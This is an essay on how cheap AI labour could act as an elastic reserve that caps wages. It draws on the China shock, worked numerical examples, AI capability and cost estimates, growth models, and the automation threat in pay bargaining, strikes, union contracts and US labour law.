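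"The China Syndrome" found no clear fall in manufacturing pay in the US areas more exposed to Chinese imports. Pay fell in other local jobs, mostly services, where people who had lost factory work competed with those already there. This fits the bargaining models, in which a worker's pay depends on the other jobs open to her. The result for factories is harder to interpret. Employers may have been unable to use the threat of Chinese suppliers to cut pay, or they may have laid off their lowest-paid workers first, which would have kept the average up.

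Comparing places also cannot show the total effect on the country, because people everywhere bought cheaper goods and some areas gained jobs. It measures only goods that arrived, so it misses any workers who accepted less because their employer might have switched to a Chinese supplier.

If AI labour follows the same pattern, the largest pay cuts could come in the jobs that displaced people move into. Americans who lost factory work could look for jobs that nobody could do from China, such as serving meals or answering an insurance customer's questions in person. AI can do some service work too, so fewer of those jobs would be safe. Employers could also switch to AI faster because it needs no factory or shipping.

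The Chinese episode also gives little reason to expect pay to recover once a reserve of labour becomes expensive. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition had stopped growing by about 2010, but the places it had hit hardest still had lower employment and income per head in 2019. By then Chinese wages had been rising for well over a decade.

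## AI labour as an elastic reserve and the wage it allows

In Lewis's model, the reserve of farm labour sets both a floor and a ceiling on factory pay. The ceiling disappears once everyone has a factory job, but the floor remains because workers can still return to farming. AI labour sets only a ceiling, equal to the price of having AI do the same work.

Like the surplus farm workers in Lewis's model, AI labour lets firms grow without raising pay. But growth does not use up AI labour, because firms can keep adding chips, power and better software. Growth in Lewis's model also raised the incomes of people who left the farms, whereas spending on AI labour goes to software companies and their suppliers.

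### The worked example with AI

The earlier example has 740 working people, and the marginal product of labour is 100 − *L*/*K*, where *L* is units of labour and *K* is units of capital. Everyone has a job once there are 10 units of capital, and pay rises as capital grows beyond that, to 38 at 12 units and 63 at 20.

Now suppose firms can buy AI labour for 50 per worker-equivalent, the amount of AI work that replaces one person. Pay rises as before until there are 14.8 units of capital, when the marginal product of 740 workers is 50, and then stays at 50. At 20 units of capital, firms want 1,000 workers at that price, so they employ all 740 people and buy 260 AI worker-equivalents.

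If the price of AI falls to 30, firms want 1,400 workers, counting both people and AI worker-equivalents. They employ 740 people and use AI for the other 660. Nobody loses a job, but everyone's pay falls to 30. If the price of AI falls to 24, firms will no longer pay the 26 it takes to attract people from subsistence work. They use AI for everything, and the 740 people return to subsistence work, where they earn 20 each if there is still enough land to support them.

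| Units of capital | AI price | AI worker-equivalents | Pay | Wages as a share of output | Profit per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 0 | 38 | 55% | 1,901 |
| 14.8 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 67% | 1,250 |
| 20 | No AI | 0 | 63 | 77% | 685 |
| 20 | 50 | 260 | 50 | 49% | 1,250 |
| 20 | 30 | 660 | 30 | 24% | 2,450 |
| 20 | 24 | 1,520 | No jobs | 0% | 2,888 |

Without AI, each new unit of capital makes labour scarcer and earns its owner less than the last. When AI labour costs 50, profit per unit of capital stays at 1,250 no matter how much owners invest, because they can always staff the next unit with AI. Investment can therefore continue indefinitely without pushing pay above 50.

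The example assumes that AI does the whole job as well as a person and that firms can buy any amount at one price. It also leaves out employers' power to hold pay below the AI price, which depends on bargaining.

### How well AI substitutes for people

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the systems complete in half of their attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public systems now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

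The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The level is less certain because it depends on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks, and people differ a lot. A systematic error in those estimates as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

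These results are for tasks whose answers a computer can check. AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

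The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. In October 2026 the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two weeks later, scored 82 per cent. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers six models tested in November, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard for an employee on any task, though two reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

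Whether AI caps a worker's pay depends on the quality of work the employer needs. A client who would accept a contractor's analysis of a data centre can use the price of AI to bargain with the contractor. Epoch cannot yet do this with its own analysts, though AI's 17-point gain between two rounds of tests suggests that this could change quickly.

A system can also beat the average person on tests and still be a poor substitute for a team. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate this with an invented economy of coders who write badly and writers who code badly. Six coders working together earn 1.49 each, about six times what they could get outside the firm. When six writers join them, everyone's pay rises to 4.13, although nobody is more skilled than before. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so adding copies does not fill gaps as adding the writers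 did.

In their model, the coders earn much more than their outside option because they are scarce. Firms can run any number of AI copies for the cost of the computing, which removes this premium for any skill the copies have. But copies do not yet work together well. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which multi-agent AI systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. A firm that doubles its AI agents may get much less than twice the work, so the effective supply of AI labour is less elastic than the supply of copies.

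### What AI labour costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, less than the previous version (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Suppose it handled Ana's insurance claims, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000 for each one. The computing would cost $1.20 a claim, or $3.60 for the three claims she might handle in an hour.

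Checking and mistakes would cost far more than the tokens. If a supervisor on $40 an hour spends six minutes on each claim, that adds $12 to the cost of replacing an hour of Ana's work. If one claim in twenty still goes wrong and costs the company $100, that adds another $15, bringing the total to $30.60. Halving the price of tokens would lower this by $1.80, while halving the number of mistakes would lower it by $7.50, so the cap on her pay depends mostly on how reliable the system is.

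The AI price includes the supervisor's wage. If displaced claims handlers compete for the supervisor's job and its pay falls to $25 an hour, the AI price of Ana's work drops to $26.10, even though the technology has not changed.

Software work is so exposed to AI partly because its output is cheap to check. Suppose a coding task takes an engineer 27 hours at $80 an hour, for a total of $2,160, and an AI system succeeds half the time at $50 an attempt. If automatic tests catch every failure, the company needs two attempts on average and pays $100, or less than $4 for each hour the engineer would have worked. If an engineer paid $80 an hour must spend ten hours reading each attempt, the cost rises to $1,700, or about $63 for each of those 27 hours.

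For firms with irregular work, AI can be cheaper than staff even when its hourly price is higher than their wage. Banerjee and Wang (2026) point out in *The Reverse Big Push* that firms buy AI as orders arrive but pay staff in slow weeks too. If an insurer pays a claims handler $30 an hour for 40 hours and claims fill only 30 of them, each hour of work costs $40. An AI system at $35 an hour would undercut her, and she would have to accept $26.25 for each of her 40 paid hours to match it.

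The best models are still too expensive for many uses. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the cost of Fable 5.2 already cannot be justified for many tasks. But the computing cost of a given amount of AI work is falling fast. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. If both figures are about right, computing spending per unit of output fell by almost nine-tenths each year.

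Total computing capacity could still limit the reserve, but comparing it with the capacity of the human brain is a poor measure of how many people AI could replace. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the world's computing capacity at about a billion trillion operations a second and the brain's at between ten thousand trillion and a million trillion, so all the world's computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The figure for the world's capacity rests on a 2023 estimate, and computers can do some work with far fewer operations than a brain. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a simple sum takes a computer one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

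If chips or electricity became scarce, the reserve would reach something like Ranis and Fei's shortage point, and the cap on pay would rise with the AI price. In the worked example with 20 units of capital, suppose the AI price starts at 30 and rises by 1 for every ten worker-equivalents that firms buy. Firms would then buy 220 worker-equivalents, and pay would be 52 instead of 30.

### What AI sellers charge

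A single seller of AI labour could charge far more than it costs to supply. In the worked example with 20 units of capital, if AI labour costs 30 to supply, the seller's most profitable price is 46.50. Firms would buy 330 worker-equivalents instead of 660, and people would earn 46.50 instead of 30. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* reaches a similar result in a fuller model. A monopolist raises the AI price and slows adoption, so the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls less than under competition, but the economy produces less.

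In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Athey and Scott Morton show how an AI monopolist could harm displaced workers. In their model, a country buys AI from a single foreign seller, and firms in one industry can combine skilled workers with either unskilled workers or AI. If the firms choose AI, the unskilled workers move to another industry, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so their pay falls.

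This fall in pay limits what the AI seller can charge. Suppose it takes one skilled worker at 40 and two unskilled workers at 20 each to make one unit of a product. A firm would then pay up to 40 for AI that replaces the unskilled pair. But once all its rivals have switched to AI, unskilled pay may be down to 12. The firm could then hire the pair for 24, so the seller cannot charge more than that. This is the reverse of the worked example, where the AI price limits pay.

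Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier and find that a monopolist typically charges right up to it. The seller can also charge each firm a fixed access fee, which lowers the most it can charge per use. With a demand elasticity of 3, meaning customers switch fairly readily between products, an access fee that adds 21 per cent to a firm's other fixed costs would lower the highest usage fee from 24 to about 18. If a regulator capped either fee, the seller would raise the other.

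Displaced workers can lose twice in this model, first when AI arrives and their pay falls, and again if the AI seller raises its price without reaching the frontier. Firms do not rehire them after the price rise, because the AI method has no unskilled jobs. The firms charge customers more and fewer stay in business, so the displaced workers' pay buys less. In the worked example, by contrast, people still do the same jobs as AI, and their pay rises with the price of AI.

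The second loss is most likely where skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the other industry. If that industry needs them in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price may even help the unskilled. The chapter also assumes that the seller's income leaves the country, which is more realistic for countries that import AI than for the United States.

Athey and Scott Morton think that competing sellers and open models, which anyone can download and run, might keep AI prices down. Competition could explain Anthropic's price cut for Fable 5.2, but so could falling costs. Stronger competition between sellers would lower the cap on pay for workers doing the same jobs as AI.

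### Why some growth models predict falling wages

Growth models of AI differ over whether the economy will keep needing people for something scarce. Korinek and Suh break all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each would need. Machines can do every task below a certain computing requirement, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. Early automation therefore raises wages, because people are still scarce in the tasks machines cannot do.

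Wages collapse once machines can do more than a certain share of tasks, even if some tasks still need people. Suppose machines can supply four times as much work as people, and each task needs the same amount of work. If machines can do 70 per cent of tasks, the other 30 per cent need more work than people can supply, because people provide only a fifth of the total. Once machines can do more than 80 per cent, the remaining tasks no longer keep everyone busy. The spare workers have to compete with machines, and since anyone can do any task in this model, everyone's pay falls to the cost of machine work.

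Investment can reverse the collapse. If machines could supply nine times as much work as people, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent, because the extra machine output would need more human work to go with it. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages fall during a burst of automation and recover once enough capital has built up. If the supply of very difficult tasks never runs out, wages can rise forever.

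If there is a most difficult task, however, wages collapse permanently once machines can do it, the point at which they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and can do everything people can. Korinek and Suh simulated reaching AGI in 20 years and in five. Output grew about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual case, while wages collapsed. Society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, perhaps those of priests and judges, even if machines could do them. Slower automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its output.

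### Wages when AI can do everything

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing, and that computing capacity will keep growing. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing needed to do her work. If it takes 5 units of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit could produce $8 of output elsewhere, she can earn up to $40 an hour.

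Better software does not necessarily lower this cap. If AI needed half as much computing for every kind of work, replacing the bookkeeper would take 2.5 units, but each unit could produce $16 elsewhere, so the cap would stay at $40. The cap would fall if AI improved faster at bookkeeping than at other work. Either way, total output would keep growing with computing capacity while wages stayed capped, so the labour share would shrink towards zero.

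In Restrepo's model, people may keep doing some work, but this does not make their labour scarce. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts. An economy cannot grow indefinitely unless it does more bottleneck work or pays ever more for it, so firms eventually automate all of it. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only because people do it for less than the computing would cost. That cost caps their pay, and the cap does not rise as the economy grows.

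The route to AGI affects how suddenly workers lose out. If computing power is the bottleneck, firms automate each task only when they have enough capacity to make it worthwhile, so wages move gradually. If software is the bottleneck, workers earn a premium for the last tasks that AI cannot do, and lose it as soon as AI learns them. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that both bottlenecks apply, because AI can do some tasks but costs too much, and lacks the judgement for others.

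Restrepo also argues that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. In his argument, a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they produced more there than they added to the AI economy, that economy would be using their labour inefficiently, which competition rules out. Their pay in the AI economy must therefore be at least as high as it was before AGI.

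The argument fails if people need other scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. In the worked example they need capital. Without AI, a unit of capital earned its owner 685. With AI priced at 30, it earns 2,450, and a zone without AI would have to pay owners that much. Its members could then earn at most 30 each, the same as firms outside the zone pay.

Restrepo's starting point, an economy with no computing, is also modest. In Korinek and Suh's basic equations, pay after the collapse equals what people would earn without machines. Both models therefore allow wages to fall far below a peak that people reached with the help of machines.

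### Why other models predict rising wages

The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning make a more general case for rising wages. They argue that the gains from new technology must go to workers if firms compete, owners can add more of everything except labour, and the return on capital goes back to its old level. The last condition fails in the worked example because, with AI at 30, the return on capital stays at 2,450 however much owners invest.

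Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation which lowers the labour share usually raises pay, because output per hour rises by more than the share falls. In US data for 1954 to 2019, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises pay by 2.4 per cent. If an hour's work produces $100 and the worker gets $60, a fall in her share to 59.4 per cent would go with a rise in pay to $61.44, which would require output per hour to rise to about $103.40.

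By their estimates, a lower labour share would raise average pay in all twelve countries they studied, and the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth over the period. The worked example shows how the result could reverse. When firms with 20 units of capital start using AI at 50, output per person rises by 24 per cent, but the labour share falls from 77 to 49 per cent, so pay falls. With a labour share of 49 per cent, output per person would have to rise by more than half to keep pay at 63.

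Autor and Kausik's data end before generative AI, and their model assumes competitive markets. They acknowledge that if firms use market power to lower the labour share, pay falls too, so their result is a weak guide to an economy with a few dominant AI sellers. Their estimates are also for average pay, which can rise while some workers lose.

In "Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium", AI raises wages unless firms can very easily substitute AI for labour. The paper puts the threshold for this well above standard estimates of substitutability. But the automation studies it cites largely concern industrial robots, and AI that does more of each job should be easier to substitute for people. In the worked example, people and AI are perfect substitutes, so AI holds wages down.

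### Who can do the work that is left

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, anyone can do any task, so surplus workers pull down everyone's pay. "The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI" assumes that people cannot change groups. While AI is replacing one group in ordinary production, that group's pay equals the price of AI, however many people it has already displaced. Pay rises in line with the economy for workers such as doctors and teachers, who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to build it. It rises faster still for people who can build AI.

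In that model, the ratio of the builders' pay to the replaceable workers' pay depends only on how productive AI is. If the two kinds of labour make up equal shares of the cost of building AI, doubling AI's productivity quadruples that ratio. Making replaceable workers scarcer would not raise their pay, because AI would do the missing workers' jobs at the same price.

| Model | What could lower pay | If some tasks stay human |
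|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Automation runs ahead of investment in machines | Pay still collapses if those tasks cannot employ enough people |
| Restrepo | AI learns the last task that made a skill scarce | Pay keeps rising only if growth depends on those tasks |
| Caselli and Manning | The return on capital stays high | Average pay can still fall if the return on capital stays high |
| Autor and Kausik | The labour share falls because of market power | The model does not separate tasks, so average pay can hide losses |
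| *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* | AI replaces a worker's own kind of labour | People who do those tasks gain, and the people AI replaces still lose |
| *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* | Firms can very easily swap labour for AI | Swapping is harder, which makes a rise in pay more likely |

These models leave out the risk that lower wages reduce spending on what firms sell. Banerjee and Wang model a local economy in which firms with full teams earn more from each extra customer, while automated firms can survive on fewer. Suppose pay is fixed, workers spend half their wages locally, and the local market is worth 2.5 times the total payroll when every firm keeps its team. Suppose also that a fully staffed firm earns 20 cents more on each dollar of local demand than an automated one. Firms then keep their workers if AI can replace less than about 45 per cent of each team,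 and automate if it can replace more than 50 per cent.

Between those figures, either outcome can last. If most firms automate, the lost wages shrink the market until the remaining teams no longer pay for themselves. Lower pay makes it cheaper to rebuild a team, which narrows this range, but it also leaves workers with less to spend. A worker who accepts a pay cut to match the AI price could still lose her job if enough other workers in the town have also taken cuts.

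## The threat of replacement in pay talks and strikes

By 2018 US unemployment was very low, yet pay was growing slowly and the labour share had fallen to about 56 per cent, from 63 per cent in 2000. Employers who cannot find staff normally have to raise pay. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggested that many employers could instead automate the jobs they could not fill.

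### How the option to automate lowers pay

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, modelled this choice quarter by quarter:

1. A firm with an unfilled job draws a random one-off cost of installing a robot to do it.
2. The firm installs the robot if that cost is less than the value of the robot minus the value of keeping the job open.
3. Otherwise it advertises. If it finds someone, the two bargain over pay. If it doesn't, it keeps the vacancy and draws a new cost next quarter.

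An open job therefore has value to the firm even before anyone takes it. That value is the chance of filling the job times the value of a worker, plus the chance of not filling it times the value the firm expects next quarter, minus the cost of advertising. The value expected next quarter includes the option to automate.

Nash bargaining sets the wage, with the value of the open job as the firm's outside option. Pay equals unemployment benefit, plus compensation for the effort of working, plus a share of the firm's gain from hiring, which is the value of a filled job minus the value of an open one. When robots get cheaper, open jobs are worth more and the gain from hiring shrinks, so pay falls even at firms that hire a person.

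Leduc and Liu set the worker's bargaining share at one half and assumed that 10 per cent of jobs end each quarter. In their model, a robot produces as much as a person, and running it costs 98 per cent of the value of its output. They estimated the cost of installing a robot by fitting the model to US unemployment, vacancies, pay and productivity from 1985 to 2018. They used no data on robots, so the strength of the threat in the model depends on that fit.

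In the model, the option to automate reduced real wage growth between 2013 and 2018 by roughly 10 per cent. It also reduced unemployment by about 2.5 percentage points on average, because firms create more jobs when they can fill them with either workers or machines. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) estimates that the labour share would have been about 59.5 per cent at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. On that estimate, automation caused about half of the fall in the labour share since 2000.

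The threat of replacement holds pay back mainly in booms, when robots become more profitable and firms are more likely to install them. A constant threat has little direct effect on the level of pay. Leduc and Liu's numbers imply that an open job is worth about 8 per cent of a quarter's output, and that removing this value would raise pay by less than 0.1 per cent if nothing else changed. The effect is small because a firm that hires someone only postpones its chance to automate, as it gets the vacancy back when the worker leaves. Robots in their model cost almost as much to run as people cost to employ, so the model is a poor guide to much cheaper AI.

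The estimated importance of the threat shrank as Leduc and Liu revised their paper. They measured how much the number of vacancies per job seeker swings compared with pay. Removing automation from their model made those relative swings 76 per cent smaller in the 2020 draft, but 36 per cent smaller in a 2023 version, retitled *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. Part of the drop may be because Leduc and Liu (2023), in their *Online Appendix*, let the output of robots be an imperfect substitute for the output of people.

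The 2023 version also tests the model on 15 US industries from 2001 to 2019. When computer equipment became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries whose work was easier to automate. This supports the model's prediction about jobs but does not test its prediction about pay. A study by Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi, summarised in National Affairs' *Real Work*, comes closer to testing the prediction about pay. Across US metropolitan areas, they found that inflation responds less to unemployment where firms have adopted more robots, and they attribute this to the threat of automation holding back pay.

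### Machines aimed at well-paid jobs

The threat of replacement lowers pay only if pay can fall. When a union contract, a licensing rule or custom fixes the wage, the employer may install the machine instead. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) studies this case, assuming that some jobs pay a fixed premium over what the same person could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a machinist earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 in another job, and a machine would do her work for $24 an hour. Her employer saves $3 an hour by automating. But the machine uses $24 of resources to free a worker who produces only $20 elsewhere, so the economy loses $4 an hour. If her pay could fall to $24, she would keep the job, her premium over the other job would shrink from $7 to $4, and the economy would lose nothing. Firms therefore automate too much when pay is rigid, and when it is flexible the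 threat of replacement is enough to transfer money from workers to owners.

Using US data for 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the jobs people lost to automation had paid about 35 per cent more than those workers' alternatives. The effect was largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each demographic group, where the best-paid jobs for people without much education tend to be. They estimated that automation caused 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups, and that the loss of this extra pay accounted for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation raised productivity by about 3 per cent through lower costs, but the loss of good jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

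Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, tested whether the threat of automation itself lowers pay. He compared US occupations by how easy experts thought they would be to automate. In the more automatable ones, pay was lower and rose less with experience. The effect was larger where more workers belonged to unions, as the Nash formula predicts if unions raise workers' bargaining share. But the automation index is for whole occupations and doesn't show which firms had already installed machines. Some of the effect could therefore come from actual automation, or from anything else that held back pay in routine work.

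### Worse jobs instead of fewer jobs

AI can also weaken workers without threatening to replace them. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) modelled an employer who cannot see how hard people work and must pay them enough to make careful work worthwhile. In their model, AI makes passable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier.

Suppose a day's work is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Careful work always succeeds, and the worker needs 30 to make up for the effort. Careless work succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and she needs only 14. If the employer pays only for success, it must offer at least 40 to make care worthwhile, because at that pay she nets an average of 10 either way. The employer keeps 60. It could instead accept careless work and offer the lowest pay she would take, which is 19 if her outside option is worth 5. It would then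 expect to keep only 41, so it offers the job that is better for her.

Now AI reduces the effort of careful work to 28 and of careless work to 6. The worker is more tempted to cut corners, so the employer would have to pay 55 to get careful work and would keep only 45. The undemanding job now needs to pay only 11 and leaves the employer 49, so the employer switches to it. Although AI has made both kinds of work easier, the worker's net gain falls from 10 to 5 and the employer's profit falls from 60 to 49.

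If the worker's outside option had been 12, the undemanding job would have had to pay 18 and left the employer 42, so the employer would have kept the better job and paid 55. Firms are therefore more likely to respond to AI by lowering job quality when workers' outside options are low. When firms earn less from good jobs, they also create fewer vacancies, which weakens workers' outside options further. Fahn and colleagues' result is theoretical, and it depends on AI helping most with work that is merely acceptable.

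### When the threat is credible

The vendor's quote held down Ana's pay at the insurance company because the company could easily have accepted it. In practice, several things can weaken such a threat.

Suppose installing the vendor's system costs $9,000 per handler, and a handler works 1,800 hours a year. If the insurer expects to use the system for five years, installation adds $1 an hour to the $35 quote, and the cap on Ana's pay rises to $36. If it expects a better product to make the system obsolete after a year, installation adds $5 and the cap rises to $40. Rapid progress in AI can therefore make employers slower to switch, even as it lowers the price of AI.

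Skills useful only at one firm protect workers less than they seem to. The labour lawyer Cynthia Estlund, in *Losing Leverage* (2023), argues that an employee's power depends on how much her leaving would hurt her employer and herself. A claims handler who knows the insurer's oldest policies is hard to replace, but other firms won't pay for that knowledge. If the insurer can record what she knows, she becomes easier to replace and still has no better offer elsewhere.

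Some AI systems can learn a job only if workers correct them or explain their own decisions. These workers can bargain over their help until the system has learned enough. Fahn and colleagues predict that where adoption needs workers' cooperation, workers will resist most in jobs that pay a premium for care. An employer with years of files from past work may not need their help, and the dispute is then over who owns that work.

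Using the threat also costs the employer money if good staff leave. Suppose the insurer uses its quote to cut the pay of 20 handlers by $2 an hour, which saves $40 an hour. If two experienced handlers leave and each departure costs the company $25 an hour until it finds a replacement, it loses more than it saves during that time. The threat is therefore safest when other employers have the same quote and staff have no better offers.

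Leduc and Liu's evidence also concerns job applicants more than existing employees like Ana. Their model fitted the US data much worse when firms could automate filled jobs instead of vacancies. Replacing an employee may involve severance, disruption and angry colleagues, while an employer can leave a vacancy empty without telling anyone why.

Threats can work even when employers rarely carry them out. Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University studied US union drives in 1998 and 1999 for *Uneasy Terrain* (2000). More than half of the employers threatened to close all or part of the workplace. The rate was 68 per cent in industries that could move easily, such as manufacturing, and 36 per cent in less mobile ones, such as health care. Unions won 38 per cent of elections where employers made such threats and 51 per cent where they did not. Only about 3 per cent of the employers who made the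 threat carried it out.

The comparison cannot prove that threats caused the defeats, since employers may have chosen to threaten workers who were already nervous. But it suggests that workers respond to what their employer could do as well as to what it usually does. AI could bring this kind of threat to workplaces that could not plausibly move abroad, such as some call centres, because their employers might switch to AI instead.

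### What a strike can stop

A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping output. Suppose a company sells $1,000 of services a day, pays $600 in wages and has $250 of other costs that continue during a strike, so its normal profit is $150 a day. The table shows what happens if AI can do some of the strikers' work, ignoring the cost of the AI.

| Output that AI keeps going | Company's daily profit during the strike | What the strike costs the company each day |
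|---|---|---|
| None | −$250 | $400 |
| 20% | −$50 | $200 |
| 40% | $150 | Nothing |
| 60% | $350 | It gains $200 |

In this case, AI that can do only 40 per cent of the work removes the strikers' leverage, because the company saves their wages during the strike. The company would lose customers in a long strike, but the strikers would also run out of savings.

This calculation assumes that the company can sell part of its output. Settling 40 per cent of claims is useful to an insurer, but a carmaker cannot sell cars that are 99 per cent complete. The Honda strikers in Foshan stopped several factories by withholding one part. If AI can do everything in a production process except one essential task, the people who do that task could gain leverage while everyone else loses it.

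### The Hollywood contracts

The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. The strike stalled production for nearly five months, according to Louisville Public Media's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023). Studios had no way to replace that many writers.

The union was concerned about pay and credit. Screenwriters earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio could save money by generating a draft with AI and hiring a writer to fix it. Čermoch's translation agency had similarly sent him machine drafts and cut his rate. In *My history with AI*, John August (2023), a member of the union's negotiating committee, explained that the WGA wanted AI text to count as neither "literary material" nor "source material", the contract terms that decide who receives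 pay and credit. It also wanted to stop studios from feeding writers' scripts into AI systems to produce new versions.

The writers won most of the first demand. WGA West's *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio can't give a writer an AI screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee, because the contract treats the writer as the first author. According to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*, studios must also tell writers when material comes from AI, and they have agreed to meet the union to discuss how they use it. Studios cannot require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it with the studio's consent, LAist reported in *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

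These rules make an AI draft useless for cutting a particular writer's fee, which removes the threat from the negotiation where it was most likely to appear. They do not stop a studio from making fewer shows or hiring fewer writers. The union also did not win a ban on training AI with scripts. It only reserved the right to argue that the contract or other laws already prohibit such training.

Writers accepted a four-year renewal of their contract in April 2026 without a strike. According to Particle's *Writers Guild Ratifies Four-Year Deal With Studios*, the AI rules largely repeat those of 2023, and minimum pay rises by about 10.5 per cent over the contract, or about 2.5 per cent a year. AP (2026) reported that the union emphasised gains in health coverage at a time when the industry was shrinking.

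The new contract runs until May 2030. Contracts usually last three years, but the studios wanted five and settled for four, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. In the vote, 4,738 members took part, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The studios gain an extra year without the risk of a strike, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). The extra year matters because the writers have fixed their AI rules until 2030, while AI systems keep improving.

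Actors approved their own four-year contract in June 2026. It allows producers to use an AI performer only if doing so brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The union expects this wording and an arbitration clause to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The strength of that limit could depend largely on whether an arbitrator counts a lower cost as additional value.

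### The East Coast ports

Dockworkers are in an unusually strong position because a port strike stops the trade of thousands of other companies. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They wanted a 77 per cent pay rise over six years and a complete ban on automation. They went back to work three days later, after employers offered about 62 per cent, and the two sides left automation for later talks.

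They settled that question in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun, and the union's members approved the contract the following month. The contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Employers may bring in some semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that need a person for only part of each lift, if they protect jobs. The dockworkers did not win a complete ban, but they kept a say in how employers use new machines.

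In June 2024 the union broke off talks because a terminal operator was using a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that let lorries in without union staff. The union said this broke the earlier contract, which had already barred fully automated terminals. Screenwriters depend on the studio's duty to tell them whether an executive used AI to produce notes on a script, because they cannot see this for themselves the way dockworkers can see a new gate or crane.

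West Coast dockworkers had made a different bargain in the 1960s, accepting mechanisation in exchange for job security. Workers can make such a bargain only while their employer still needs their consent to automate.

### What US law allows

US law protects the right to strike, but in *Mackay Radio* (1938) the Supreme Court allowed employers to permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions. Employers may not permanently replace workers who strike over the employer's violations of labour law. Estlund notes that nearly all other advanced industrial democracies reject the *Mackay* rule, and that US employers have used or threatened permanent replacement more often since the 1970s, including during union drives.

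The leading cases do not settle whether an employer may permanently give strikers' jobs to AI. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, reviews them on the labour law blog OnLabor. In *Fleetwood Trailer* (1967), the Supreme Court held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back must have "legitimate and substantial business justifications". The Court acknowledged an argument that greater efficiency could be such a justification. But a federal appeals court later found that an employer's secret hiring of permanent replacements showed an unlawful aim of breaking the union. Gantt argues that courts should presume retaliation when an employer automates during a strike, unless the employer proves otherwise. The question would not arise if the employer installed the system before talks began.

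Outside strikes, unionised employers may have to bargain before they bring in AI, depending on why they want it. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Supreme Court required a company to bargain before contracting out its maintenance work, because the company wanted to cut labour costs and had not changed its basic business. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) the Court did not require bargaining over a decision to close part of a business. An insurer that replaces Ana's team to save wages resembles the company in *Fibreboard*. An insurer that uses AI to sell a new kind of policy has a better case for not bargaining. Many employers will have both motives.

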